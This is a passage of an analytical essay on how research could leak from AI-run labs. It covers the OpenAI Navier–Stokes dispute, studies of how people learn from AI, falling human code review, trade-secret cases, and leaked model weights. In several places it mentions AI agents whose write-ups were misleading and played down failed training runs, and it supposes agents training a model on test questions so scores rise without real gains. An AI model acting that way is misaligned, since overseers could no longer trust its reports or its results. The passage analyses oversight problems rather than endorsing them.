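OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On September 1, its researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training an unusually capable new model since August 28 and decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems. Separate groups of agents worked on each version of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others worked on easier problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in which no outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them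 the Euler solution, and used its coding tool Codex to pool the groups' most useful ideas. On September 5, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had the Navier–Stokes proof.

Buckmaster says information about the pair's progress had reached OpenAI before it started. On September 6, OpenAI staff told him that their model had proved blowup with a smooth force. He took the word "forced" as a warning sign because he knew of almost nobody else working that way, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. He had also put drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked whether the model had seen or trained on them, and says he was told that it did not look up user data but got no answer about training. He has said he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data and isn't accusing anyone.

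OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It first said that de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The next day, it said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training, as reported in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. OpenAI also points out that its Euler result differs from theirs because it used no outside force.

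Comparing the proofs doesn't settle the question. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. But the European Mathematical Society (2026) described the proof's strategy as closely related to one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, in work that OpenAI's paper cites. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the method there, with or without a tip about where to look.

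### How small a useful hint can be

If OpenAI's account is right, a rumor with no mathematics in it was enough to start the effort. The rumor was also inaccurate, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem with a smooth force, not a Millennium problem. But it led OpenAI, which had a strong new model, to attempt a proof, and the company had one within days. OpenAI might well have run the same test a few weeks later without the rumor, which may have affected only the timing.

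Tao wrote in a post quoted by Live Science that even a rumor of someone working on a major problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas.

If Buckmaster's suspicion is right, the hint also included something about the method, such as "use a smooth force". Someone could repeat that after one conversation without understanding any of the proof. From it, OpenAI would have learned which two of the four versions to concentrate on and which handful of papers to read. That would save a lot of work for a team that has to choose one approach, but less for OpenAI, which says it could try all four versions at once.

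The drafts in Codex would have been a much larger leak. They contained the pair's actual arguments, and a model trained on them could have used those arguments without anyone understanding or even reading the drafts. If OpenAI's later denial is correct, this did not happen.

A rumor would usually be less useful to a rival AI company than it was here. The Navier–Stokes problem is famous, its four versions are in print, and a computer can check the answer. If an overseer told a rival only that the lab had halved the cost of training, the rival would know that this was possible but would have no short list of approaches to try, so the name of the method would help it much more.

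OpenAI's own researchers were very much like overseers. They chose the problems, moved agents between them and decided when to pool ideas. But Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematical research, said the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't meaningfully contribute to the mathematics, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

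Even so, OpenAI could describe the solution in plain words within days. A vortex spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti, and the terms in the equations grow very large but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. A specialist would learn something from this, although most of the difficulty is in making the terms cancel. Overseers could probably leak a description at about this level of detail for many of their agents' results.

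Someone who understood the mathematics could convey more by phone. On September 8, Tao (2026) wrote that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone, and went on to summarize the broad strategy in a paragraph. But the strategy came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Tao already knew the field well, so the call is weak evidence about how easily people can pass on ideas that only an AI has had.

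### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

Buckmaster compared the September results to the 1997 match in which the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, take up the comparison and ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Chess players have kept learning from machines since the Deep Blue match, and one experiment tested whether they could learn ideas that no human had taught the machine.

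In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in the journal PNAS), Lisa Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its internal calculations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and games between people did not already contain it.

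Four top grandmasters then solved chess puzzles that illustrated the patterns. Next, they saw the moves AlphaZero would have played in those puzzles, with no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same patterns, and all four did better than on the first set.

This is encouraging evidence that people can learn some of what an AI knows even when nobody has put it into words. But only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. The researchers had also chosen patterns that were easy to teach, and the grandmasters were exceptionally good students because they could connect a new pattern to the many positions they already recognized.

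An overseer who watched agents choose experiments for months might pick up some of their judgment in the same way, though more slowly than with chess puzzles, because it can take weeks to find out whether a research choice was right. A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move in a new position may still be unable to explain to another player how to find it. An overseer who had learned this way might likewise be more useful to a rival as an employee than as an informant.

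## Anthropic's engineers: what staff understand of work that AI does

Engineers at an AI company have to supervise many pieces of AI work at once, whereas mathematicians who study an AI's proof can spend weeks on one result. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they work with its model Claude. It also interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code.

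On average, the respondents used Claude in 59% of their daily work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to it, mostly because they had to check what it produced. They tended to hand over tasks that were dull, self-contained or easy to verify, and kept design decisions and planning for themselves. Someone who chooses a design and checks the result can explain both to a rival, so in 2025 the staff's ignorance would have done very little to prevent leaks.

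Some of them were already noticing gaps, though. One engineer pointed out that debugging by hand means reading a lot of irrelevant code, which builds up a picture of the whole system. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns less. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details instantly when talking to teammates, but now had to ask AI. That engineer would also have trouble describing the tool to a rival from memory.

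Others did work they could not have done alone. An engineer who normally worked on servers built a complex user interface and told the surprised designers, "Claude did this - I just prompted it." One senior engineer mostly used Claude when they already knew the right answer, but would have worried more about losing skills earlier in their career. Supervising Claude takes the same coding skills that may fade when people rely on it too much, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision."

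The answers are old and were not anonymous, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic says its engineers still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", which is close to the position of the sidelined managers in *AI 2027*.

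By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, according to figures cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the work. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

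Staff who don't read the code may still know the idea behind it. An Anthropic employee said in 2026 that people have the ideas and models implement and test them much faster than before. When work is divided this way, staff know the ideas, which are the easiest part of the research to leak. That would change only once models came up with most of the ideas too.

### Learning to code with AI help

Engineers could be wrong about their own fading skills, but an experiment has also tested how AI affects learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to learn Trio, a library none of them had used before, for writing Python programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz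 without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was widest on questions about debugging, probably because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster.

Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the participants' screens and found six ways of using the assistant.

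| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
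| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The people who asked for explanations did about as well as those who had no AI, even when the AI wrote their code. This matters for an AI-run lab, where overseers will rarely write code but can always ask about it. However, the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

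Other trials had similar results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI did better on a later test without it, and some of the gain remained after a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, attributes those gains mostly to students who had the AI explain concepts. It also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help made people worse at working alone afterwards, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. So how much overseers learn about their agents' research probably depends on whether they have the time and curiosity to ask about it.

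### When output outruns review

Staff are likely to have little time to understand the work that AI does. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The average developer went from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and by then the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

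The number of changes per reviewer doubled too. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of the changes afterwards, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects.

By the end, about a third of the changes had no human reviewer. These figures don't measure how much anyone understood, because the person who asked for a change may have read it, and a reviewer who approved it without comment may still have understood it. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in public AI projects, where human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026.

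Staff at an AI lab would presumably look harder at a change to the main training run than at a routine bug fix. If so, they would know more about the few big improvements than about the thousands of small ones. The big improvements are also the easiest to describe to a rival.

### Three levels of understanding

These studies measure understanding in different ways, from quiz scores to comments on code. For leaks, the useful distinction is between three things an overseer might know about a new method:

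- **That it works.** The overseer knows the lab has cut the cost of training by a third, and perhaps which team did it.
- **What it is.** The overseer can describe the idea in a few sentences.
- **How to rebuild it.** The overseer could write a working version, choose the settings and fix it when it fails.

How much an overseer needs to know depends on the job. An executive who decides whether to pay for a training run mainly needs to know that the method works, what it costs and what could go wrong. Executives may learn more, since insights can end up in slideshows for leadership, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

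Someone who approves experiments needs to know the method. Otherwise they can't tell whether a test was fair or whether another team has already tried the same thing.

A safety reviewer should be able to trace what data the model was trained on, what behavior the training rewarded and what the agents changed. The reviewer could probably skip the optimizations that only make the chips run faster.

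Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call a comprehension audit. Independent auditors would spend perhaps ninety minutes questioning the people responsible for a piece of research, who could not use AI to work out their answers. To pass, they would need to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behavior and the decisions made along the way. They would not have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, which the whole field struggles to do. If they failed, the lab would have to hold back any release that depended on the work.

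The proposal is still untried, but a team that passed would be close to rebuilding the method and could therefore leak nearly all of it. However, the standard applies to the team as a whole. One person can answer for the design and another for the code, so a lab could pass without any one person knowing everything.

### An invented briefing

The following one-page briefing is invented, including the numbers. In it, an AI agent asks an overseer to approve a change to a training run.

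| Part | Text of the briefing | Help to a rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Please approve a new way of choosing documents for the training run that starts on Monday. | Some, because it narrows the search |
| Result | The new method reaches the old score with 30% less computing. | Some, because the rival learns that such a saving is possible |
| Scale | It saved 5% on our smallest model and 30% on our largest. | A lot, because the rival would know not to give up after a small test |
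| Method | A small model, trained first, predicts which documents the main model can still learn from. The run skips the others. | A lot, because this is the main idea |
| Settings | Skip 40% of the documents. Update the predictions every 2,000 steps, or training becomes unstable. | A lot, if the rival's setup is similar |
| Failed attempts | Eleven other ways of choosing documents saved nothing on the largest model. | Some, and more if a list is attached |
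| Risks | Scores in three rare languages fell by 2%. Safety tests showed no change. | Little |
| Fallback | The team can return to the old method within a day. | None |

An overseer who remembered only the method would give the rival something like the plain-language descriptions in the GPT-2 test. Those descriptions helped the agents of 2025 very little, though newer agents could probably do more with them. If the overseer also remembered the settings, the leak would be closer to pseudocode. Someone could repeat the figures on scale without understanding the method at all.

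If the lab protects its secret by deleting the method, the settings and the failed attempts, the overseer sees a 30% saving and unchanged safety test results, and has little reason to refuse.

If the agents had trained the small model partly on questions from the lab's own tests, it would favor documents that resemble those questions, and the main model would score well on the tests without being any better in general. An overseer who knew that a small model chose the documents could ask what the agents had trained it on. The shortened briefing omits that detail, which is the one a rival would most like to have, so an overseer who read only the briefing wouldn't know to ask.

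The conflict is weaker for some kinds of research. If agents find a faster way to do exactly the same calculation, an overseer can check that the old and new outputs match without knowing how the new method works. Changes to data or rewards are harder to approve without understanding them because they alter what the model learns.

### Reporting results and risks without the method

A lab might reply that overseers can judge most work from its results and risks alone. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 attempted something similar, arguing that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) conducted an external review of that argument, using some material that Anthropic had not published.

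METR found that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion. The argument relied partly on a small survey of how staff used the model, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

This somewhat supports the reply, since the faults METR describes concern survey evidence and reasoning, which a reviewer can check without learning a training recipe. But an outsider can find a miscounted survey answer much more easily than a small model that was trained on the test questions. METR also had more information than the published report contained.

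Epoch AI's experiment with research agents is a harder test, because the agents' write-ups were misleading and the researchers had to read the transcripts. Anyone who reads such transcripts will also learn how the method works.

A lab could compromise by letting a few reviewers see everything and telling the other overseers only whether the work passed. Bodkin and colleagues propose auditors who would work much like this. The auditors would learn the lab's proprietary methods and have access to its source code, and their reports would be as confidential as the research. Other people could get a redacted version.

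That would cut the number of people who could leak a method, but the reviewers themselves would know a great deal. If staff failed to understand a quarter of the lab's projects, auditors would need to examine 17 projects at random to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure:

1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99

At 17 audits a quarter, the auditors would together study nearly 70 projects a year. Few other people in an AI-run lab would understand so much of its research, so a rival would have good reason to approach them. Kokotajlo's argument that leaks would nearly stop depends on nobody having the sensitive knowledge, but these auditors would have some of it.

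### Asking the lab's own AI

Overseers could leak more than they already know, because they can also ask the AI. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, 42% of respondents used Claude every day to understand existing code. One employee asked Claude 80–90% of their questions, many of which they would once have asked colleagues. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports similar use outside Anthropic, with 79% of developers using AI to understand code changes or guide their review.

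The overseer with the shortened briefing could therefore ask an agent how the new method chooses documents. If the answer made sense, the overseer could ask for pseudocode, the best settings and the mistakes to avoid. The experiment with Trio suggests that people can learn a fair amount this way. Even an overseer who understood none of the answers could copy them onto paper.

A comprehension audit would miss this because people can't use AI to answer its questions. That rule makes sense for testing whether they can supervise the work, but someone who failed could still get a full explanation from the lab's AI afterwards. The lab would therefore be wrong to take the failure as a sign that its secrets were safe.

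An overseer who relies on the AI would be less useful to a rival after leaving the lab, because they could no longer look up answers to the rival engineers' follow-up questions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a small version of this problem with logic puzzles. Once they no longer had the AI, people who had asked it for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help. Either way, a rival should not assume that a recruit can do alone what they did with the lab's agents.

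The AI's explanation could also be as misleading as the write-ups in Epoch's test, and an overseer who didn't understand the research would have trouble noticing.

### Whether a lab can limit the answers

An overseer might also learn things by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list code assistants among 44 ways an insight can leak, and report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly concerned about internal AI tools. Someone could ask about one project and get an answer that draws on another, because the assistant can search the whole codebase.

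The obvious remedy is to give the assistant no more access than the person using it. Several measures in the RAND study's security levels would help. At the second level, a lab grants access according to a person's role and shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the third, the lab's login system enforces the boundaries between compartments, and the lab records attempts to cross them. At the fourth, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an assistant with only the keys to one could not read files from another.

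These measures work if the assistant looks up its answers in files. But if the lab has trained the model on its own research records, some of the answers may be in the weights, where file permissions don't apply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend controlling the use of insights as training data, starting at the second level. If a lab left its most sensitive research out of training, its agents would presumably work more slowly, unless they could look up what the lab had already tried.

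Permissions are also harder to set for overseers than for most staff. An engineer on one project usually doesn't need the details of the others, but someone deciding which experiments should get more computing power has to compare them across projects. The lab could give each overseer only a few projects. But agents might then make changes in two projects that are dangerous only in combination, and no single overseer would see both.

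## Files, code and recordings taken from AI companies

An overseer could save an AI agent's answers and leak them while understanding only a small part, as some nuclear spies did with the documents they carried. Three disputes in American courts concern people who took, or allegedly tried to take, files, code or recordings from AI companies. Only one has led to a verdict, and nobody has shown in any of them that a rival built something from the material.

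### Google's chip and data center files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on linking thousands of AI chips to act as one supercomputer. From spring 2022 to spring 2023, he transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents were trade secrets. The Wire China reports that 2,425 pages were allegedly secret, about one in six of those he transferred.

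The secrets taken from Google concerned the hardware and software used to train and run AI models, not the models themselves. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems built from graphics chips (GPUs), a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

Ding did not need to understand the documents to copy them. He knew some of the material from his job, but it is unclear how much. A recruiter told him that one Chinese company thought he had too little experience in developing GPUs. Ding later told investors that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built, or could build, a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips.

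A prosecutor told the jury that Ding wanted more than "his knowledge and experience could get him" and used the files to get it, copying more documents when investors asked for technical details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The government's experts testified that the documents would let him skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. Steve Novak, an expert for the defense, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents.

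Nobody tested this. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the alleged secrets to anyone or had opened the files after uploading them, but they alleged that a product video he made for a Chinese start-up program showed technology that Google had built. The experts on both sides may have been partly right, since a document can spare an engineer many decisions even if it isn't enough to build from.

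Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025, they expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge saw no sign that Ding had meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

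On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

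The defense also said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). If so, compartmentalization could have kept some of the documents from Ding, though an engineer in his job would still have needed others.

### xAI's code and a job candidate's presentation

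Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is in a dispute over both copied code and an engineer's own knowledge. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former xAI employees had taken secrets with them, including source code for its chatbot Grok. It is also suing one of those employees, the engineer Xuechen Li, separately.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. According to the Daily Journal, she wrote that Li and another former employee had transferred xAI's source code to personal devices, but that nothing indicated OpenAI had told or encouraged them to. *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* reports that two former employees admitted taking confidential information, and that one also took a recording of a staff meeting. Lin was ruling only on whether xAI's allegations would be enough for a case against OpenAI, not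 on what Li had done.

xAI then rewrote its complaint to focus on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting. It claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, and wanted techniques that Li understood. Lin dismissed this version too, in June 2026, and did not allow xAI to try again. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. At the time of that ruling, the suit against Li was still open, and Li had denied wrongdoing.

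Anyone with access can copy source code, but only someone who understands a technique can explain it to experts and answer their questions. An overseer from an AI-run lab could tell an interviewer which projects had succeeded, but might not be able to explain how they worked. In that case, a rival would learn less from hiring the lab's staff and would have more reason to want its files.

That change would probably help the lab. The law generally lets an engineer who moves to a rival use skills learned in the old job. Ding made a similar point in a message to the chairman of a Chinese start-up, writing that confidentiality rules covered documents but not what a person knew after leaving. He overstated it, because information can still be a trade secret when someone carries it only in memory. But copying files is easier to prove, and much easier to prosecute, than using remembered know-how.

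Proving that a rival used the files is harder. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that the court never addressed how xAI could show that OpenAI had used stolen secrets. xAI's lawyers had told the court that they could not have evidence of OpenAI urging anyone to take code until discovery, when each side has to hand over documents, but the suit ended before that stage.

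So the lack of proven use in these cases is only weak evidence that rivals get little from stolen research. A recipient could also have its AI agents study the code and write a new program that works the same way but shares no lines with the original. The person who took the code would not need to understand it, because the agents would, and the original owner might never recognize the new program. No one has shown that this happened with the xAI code or the Google documents.

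### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier. On October 9, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes the engineer as a member of a product team.

The Justice Department says people regularly use the room to discuss proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments. It also says the engineer had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there, and that security staff found a second, similar recorder in his bag (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*).

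These are allegations, and the engineer is presumed innocent unless convicted. The defense has asked the public to withhold judgment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports the charge as using or endeavoring to use a device to intercept conversations, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the recorder captured anything valuable. The charge does not include passing a recording to anyone.

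Whoever installed the recorder would not have needed to understand the research. A recording also avoids errors of memory, such as the one the journalist made in writing up Theodore Hall's account of the atomic bomb. Eight hours of meetings come to about 70,000 words at a normal speaking pace. A recipient's AI could transcribe the recording, explain the jargon and pick out the passages about training methods.

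A hidden microphone picks up only what people say. In a human-run lab, someone in the room can often explain why a method works, but executives at an AI-run lab might discuss what a method saved, what it cost and when to use it without anyone present being able to describe it. The staff's ignorance would therefore protect the lab better against secret recordings than against the copying of files.

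This protection is incomplete. If an executive asks an AI agent to explain a result aloud, or an overseer reads out a briefing, the recorder captures the explanation. Even executives who understand nothing about a method reveal something when they decide to devote most of next month's computing to it.

### What code and documents leave out

A copied program contains every setting it needs to run, so it is more complete than a laser builder's circuit diagram. But it leaves out a lot that a rival would want to know.

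Code mostly contains the version that worked. In the invented briefing above, a training run skips 40% of the documents. A rival with the code would see that number, but wouldn't know whether skipping 50% had ruined the largest model or whether nobody had tried it. A rival that copies everything exactly doesn't need to know this, but one that uses different data does, because the best number may be different and each wrong guess could waste a large training run.

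The reasons for a choice are often missing too. A strange line of code might be essential to the method, a fix for a fault in one kind of chip, or something an engineer added in a hurry and forgot. A rival that can't tell which may keep a fix for chips it doesn't use. The British laser builders made a similar mistake when they tried to machine their electrodes far more precisely than necessary.

Some code and documents also make sense only on the lab's own machines. After one of Ding's job interviews, the recruiter passed on a company's worry that Google employees might not adapt well elsewhere, because Google had built most of its infrastructure itself and integrated it closely. The same worry applies to Google's documents. In early 2023, Ding and the start-up's chairman discussed building a supercomputer, preferably with Nvidia chips. For that, the documents on Google's GPU systems would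 have been more useful than those on its own TPUs, because the TPU documents would have needed much more reworking. In a pitch to investors that November, Ding promised to replicate Google's platform and then adapt it to "domestic conditions", and the adapting may have been harder.

### Why an AI-run lab's files may leave out less

An AI agent's log can include its plan and its stated reasons for trying something else, as well as its commands and failed runs. Such a log would contain much of what is missing from the code, and someone taking the code could take the log too.

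The failed experiments are probably the most valuable part. Suppose a rival knows of twelve ways to choose training documents, only one of which works on a large model. If it tests them in random order, it will need an average of 6.5 tests to reach the one that works:

(1 + 12) / 2 = 6.5

With the lab's logs, it would need one test. If each test ties up thousands of chips for a week, the logs would save it more than a month.

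Logs can also be more accurate than reports. In Epoch AI's test, the transcripts showed repeated training runs that the agents had played down in their write-ups or left out. A rival that had the write-ups but not the transcripts might have wasted weeks on methods that did little.

The reasons recorded in an agent's log may not be the real ones, because language models can give plausible explanations for choices they made on other grounds. The log also doesn't contain the skills the agent acquired in training, which are in its weights, or the decisions people reached in conversation and their reasons, such as why they dropped a promising project. A log full of references to the lab's internal tools might be hard to follow elsewhere, though a recipient's AI could probably work out what many of the tools did.

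The records of an AI-run lab would differ only in degree from those of a human-run lab. People who do AI research already use software that stores the settings and results of each run, and code repositories keep a history of changes. But people rarely write down why they expected something to work or what they concluded when it didn't. AI agents often do, because they need the notes to continue a long task or to hand it over to another agent.

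The logs would take a very long time to read but little space to store. The Claude session that produced the 3SUM algorithm ran to 16 million output tokens, or about 12 million words if a token averages three-quarters of a word. Ding's 14,000 pages, thousands of which were screenshots, would come to about 7 million words at 500 words a page. So that one session may have produced more text than Ding took in a year. The session's output, stored as plain text, would take up roughly as much space as a few dozen photographs.

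A lab could protect itself by deleting the logs once a project ended, but it would lose its best means of checking what the agents had done, including whether they had cheated or tampered with something. It would also have to repeat failed experiments its agents no longer had a record of. A more practical approach would be to keep the logs, let very few people copy them, and let most overseers search or read only the parts they need.

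### Could the carrier find the right files?

Someone who doesn't understand the research may not be able to tell which of millions of files matter. An overseer might copy a thousand logs and later discover that they all described failures.

This objection is weaker the more the carrier can take. Someone who can take everything doesn't have to choose, and the recipient's AI can sort the material afterwards. Something similar happened on a small scale in Ding's case. About five in six of the pages he took contained no alleged trade secrets, and the judge thought the theft was disorganized, but the jury still found that he had stolen trade secrets in all seven of the government's categories. However, his case is weak evidence about a carrier who understands nothing, because Ding was copying documents about his own field.

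Taking everything is also riskier, since a lab is more likely to notice a huge transfer than a small one. A cautious carrier would have to choose which files to take, but might not need to understand the research to choose well. The table shows this with an invented lab that has 100,000 files, 100 of which matter to a rival. The carrier can take only 100 files, and picks them at random from the smallest group that seems relevant.

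| What the carrier knows | Files to pick from | Files that matter among them | Useful files taken, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Which project produced the lab's biggest gain | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Which method from that project is in the newest model | 200 | 20 | 10 |

Knowing the name of the right project makes the theft 25 times as productive, and knowing the method makes it 100 times as productive. A person can know both without understanding how the method works. Overseers usually would, because their job is to compare projects and decide which results go into the next model. An employee who maintains the office network might have access to as many files but would be much closer to the first row.

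The table counts each file separately, which makes taking working code look easier than it is. A program may depend on dozens of others, so ten useful files out of twenty might not run without the rest. Whoever picks the files must either have the technical knowledge to see which ones belong together or be able to take the whole folder.

The recipient can also tell the carrier what to look for. In August 2022, the start-up's chairman sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Google's internal network, asked whether he knew it, and suggested that he tell the company's staff about it. Ding said it would be better to do that when he was back in China. Soviet officers did this more systematically by sending questions to their sources. A rival AI company would know where its own models were weak and could ask for files on those areas.

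But if an AI-run lab's agents discovered a kind of method that nobody outside had imagined, a rival receiving leaks would not know to ask for it, and an overseer who didn't understand it might not recognize its importance. The best clue would then be how the lab divides its computing, since a method that gets a large share is probably important.

The objection is therefore strongest for someone who has little time, little space for files and no knowledge of the lab's priorities. Compartmentalization makes such people more common, because someone who sees only a small part of the research can't easily compare it with the rest. The objection is weaker for senior overseers, who see the most research, and it hardly applies to model weights, since nearly everyone at a lab knows which model is the newest.

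## Model weights: what a stolen model gives a rival

A thief can pick out the file for a lab's newest model without understanding any research. The leaks so far suggest that the people who receive a model also need little understanding of the research.

### Leaked models from 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to selected researchers, approving requests case by case. About a week after Meta started taking requests, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies spread quickly across the internet, CyberScoop reported. Somebody also proposed adding the link to Meta's code page. By March 4, an outsider had loaded the version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) into about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory and was trying out prompts.

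People could also improve LLaMA without repeating the training that Meta had paid for. Researchers at Stanford trained it further to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They were not misusing the leak. *Runaway LLaMA* notes that they held back Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. But anyone with the leaked file could have trained the model further in a similar way.

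In January 2024, a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an old Mistral model, leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat. Mistral had watermarked the copy, which may have helped to trace it but didn't stop anyone from using it. In outsiders' first tests, it mostly matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, The Decoder reported. On one test it beat every model except GPT-4. The leaker worked for a customer, so they probably knew little about how Mistral had trained the model.

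A more recent theft involved Fireworks AI, which runs other companies' models and has more than 10,000 customers. It discovered a break-in on October 6, 2026. Later that month, hackers attacked one of its cloud providers and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The hackers were after money and seem to have wanted access keys to resell, but they also accessed some weights belonging to a few customers. One Chinese-language report, *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), describes those weights as incomplete, while another, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), describes them as unfinished. It is hard to say what the hackers gained, because a model saved partway through training will usually run, whereas a file with pieces missing may be useless.

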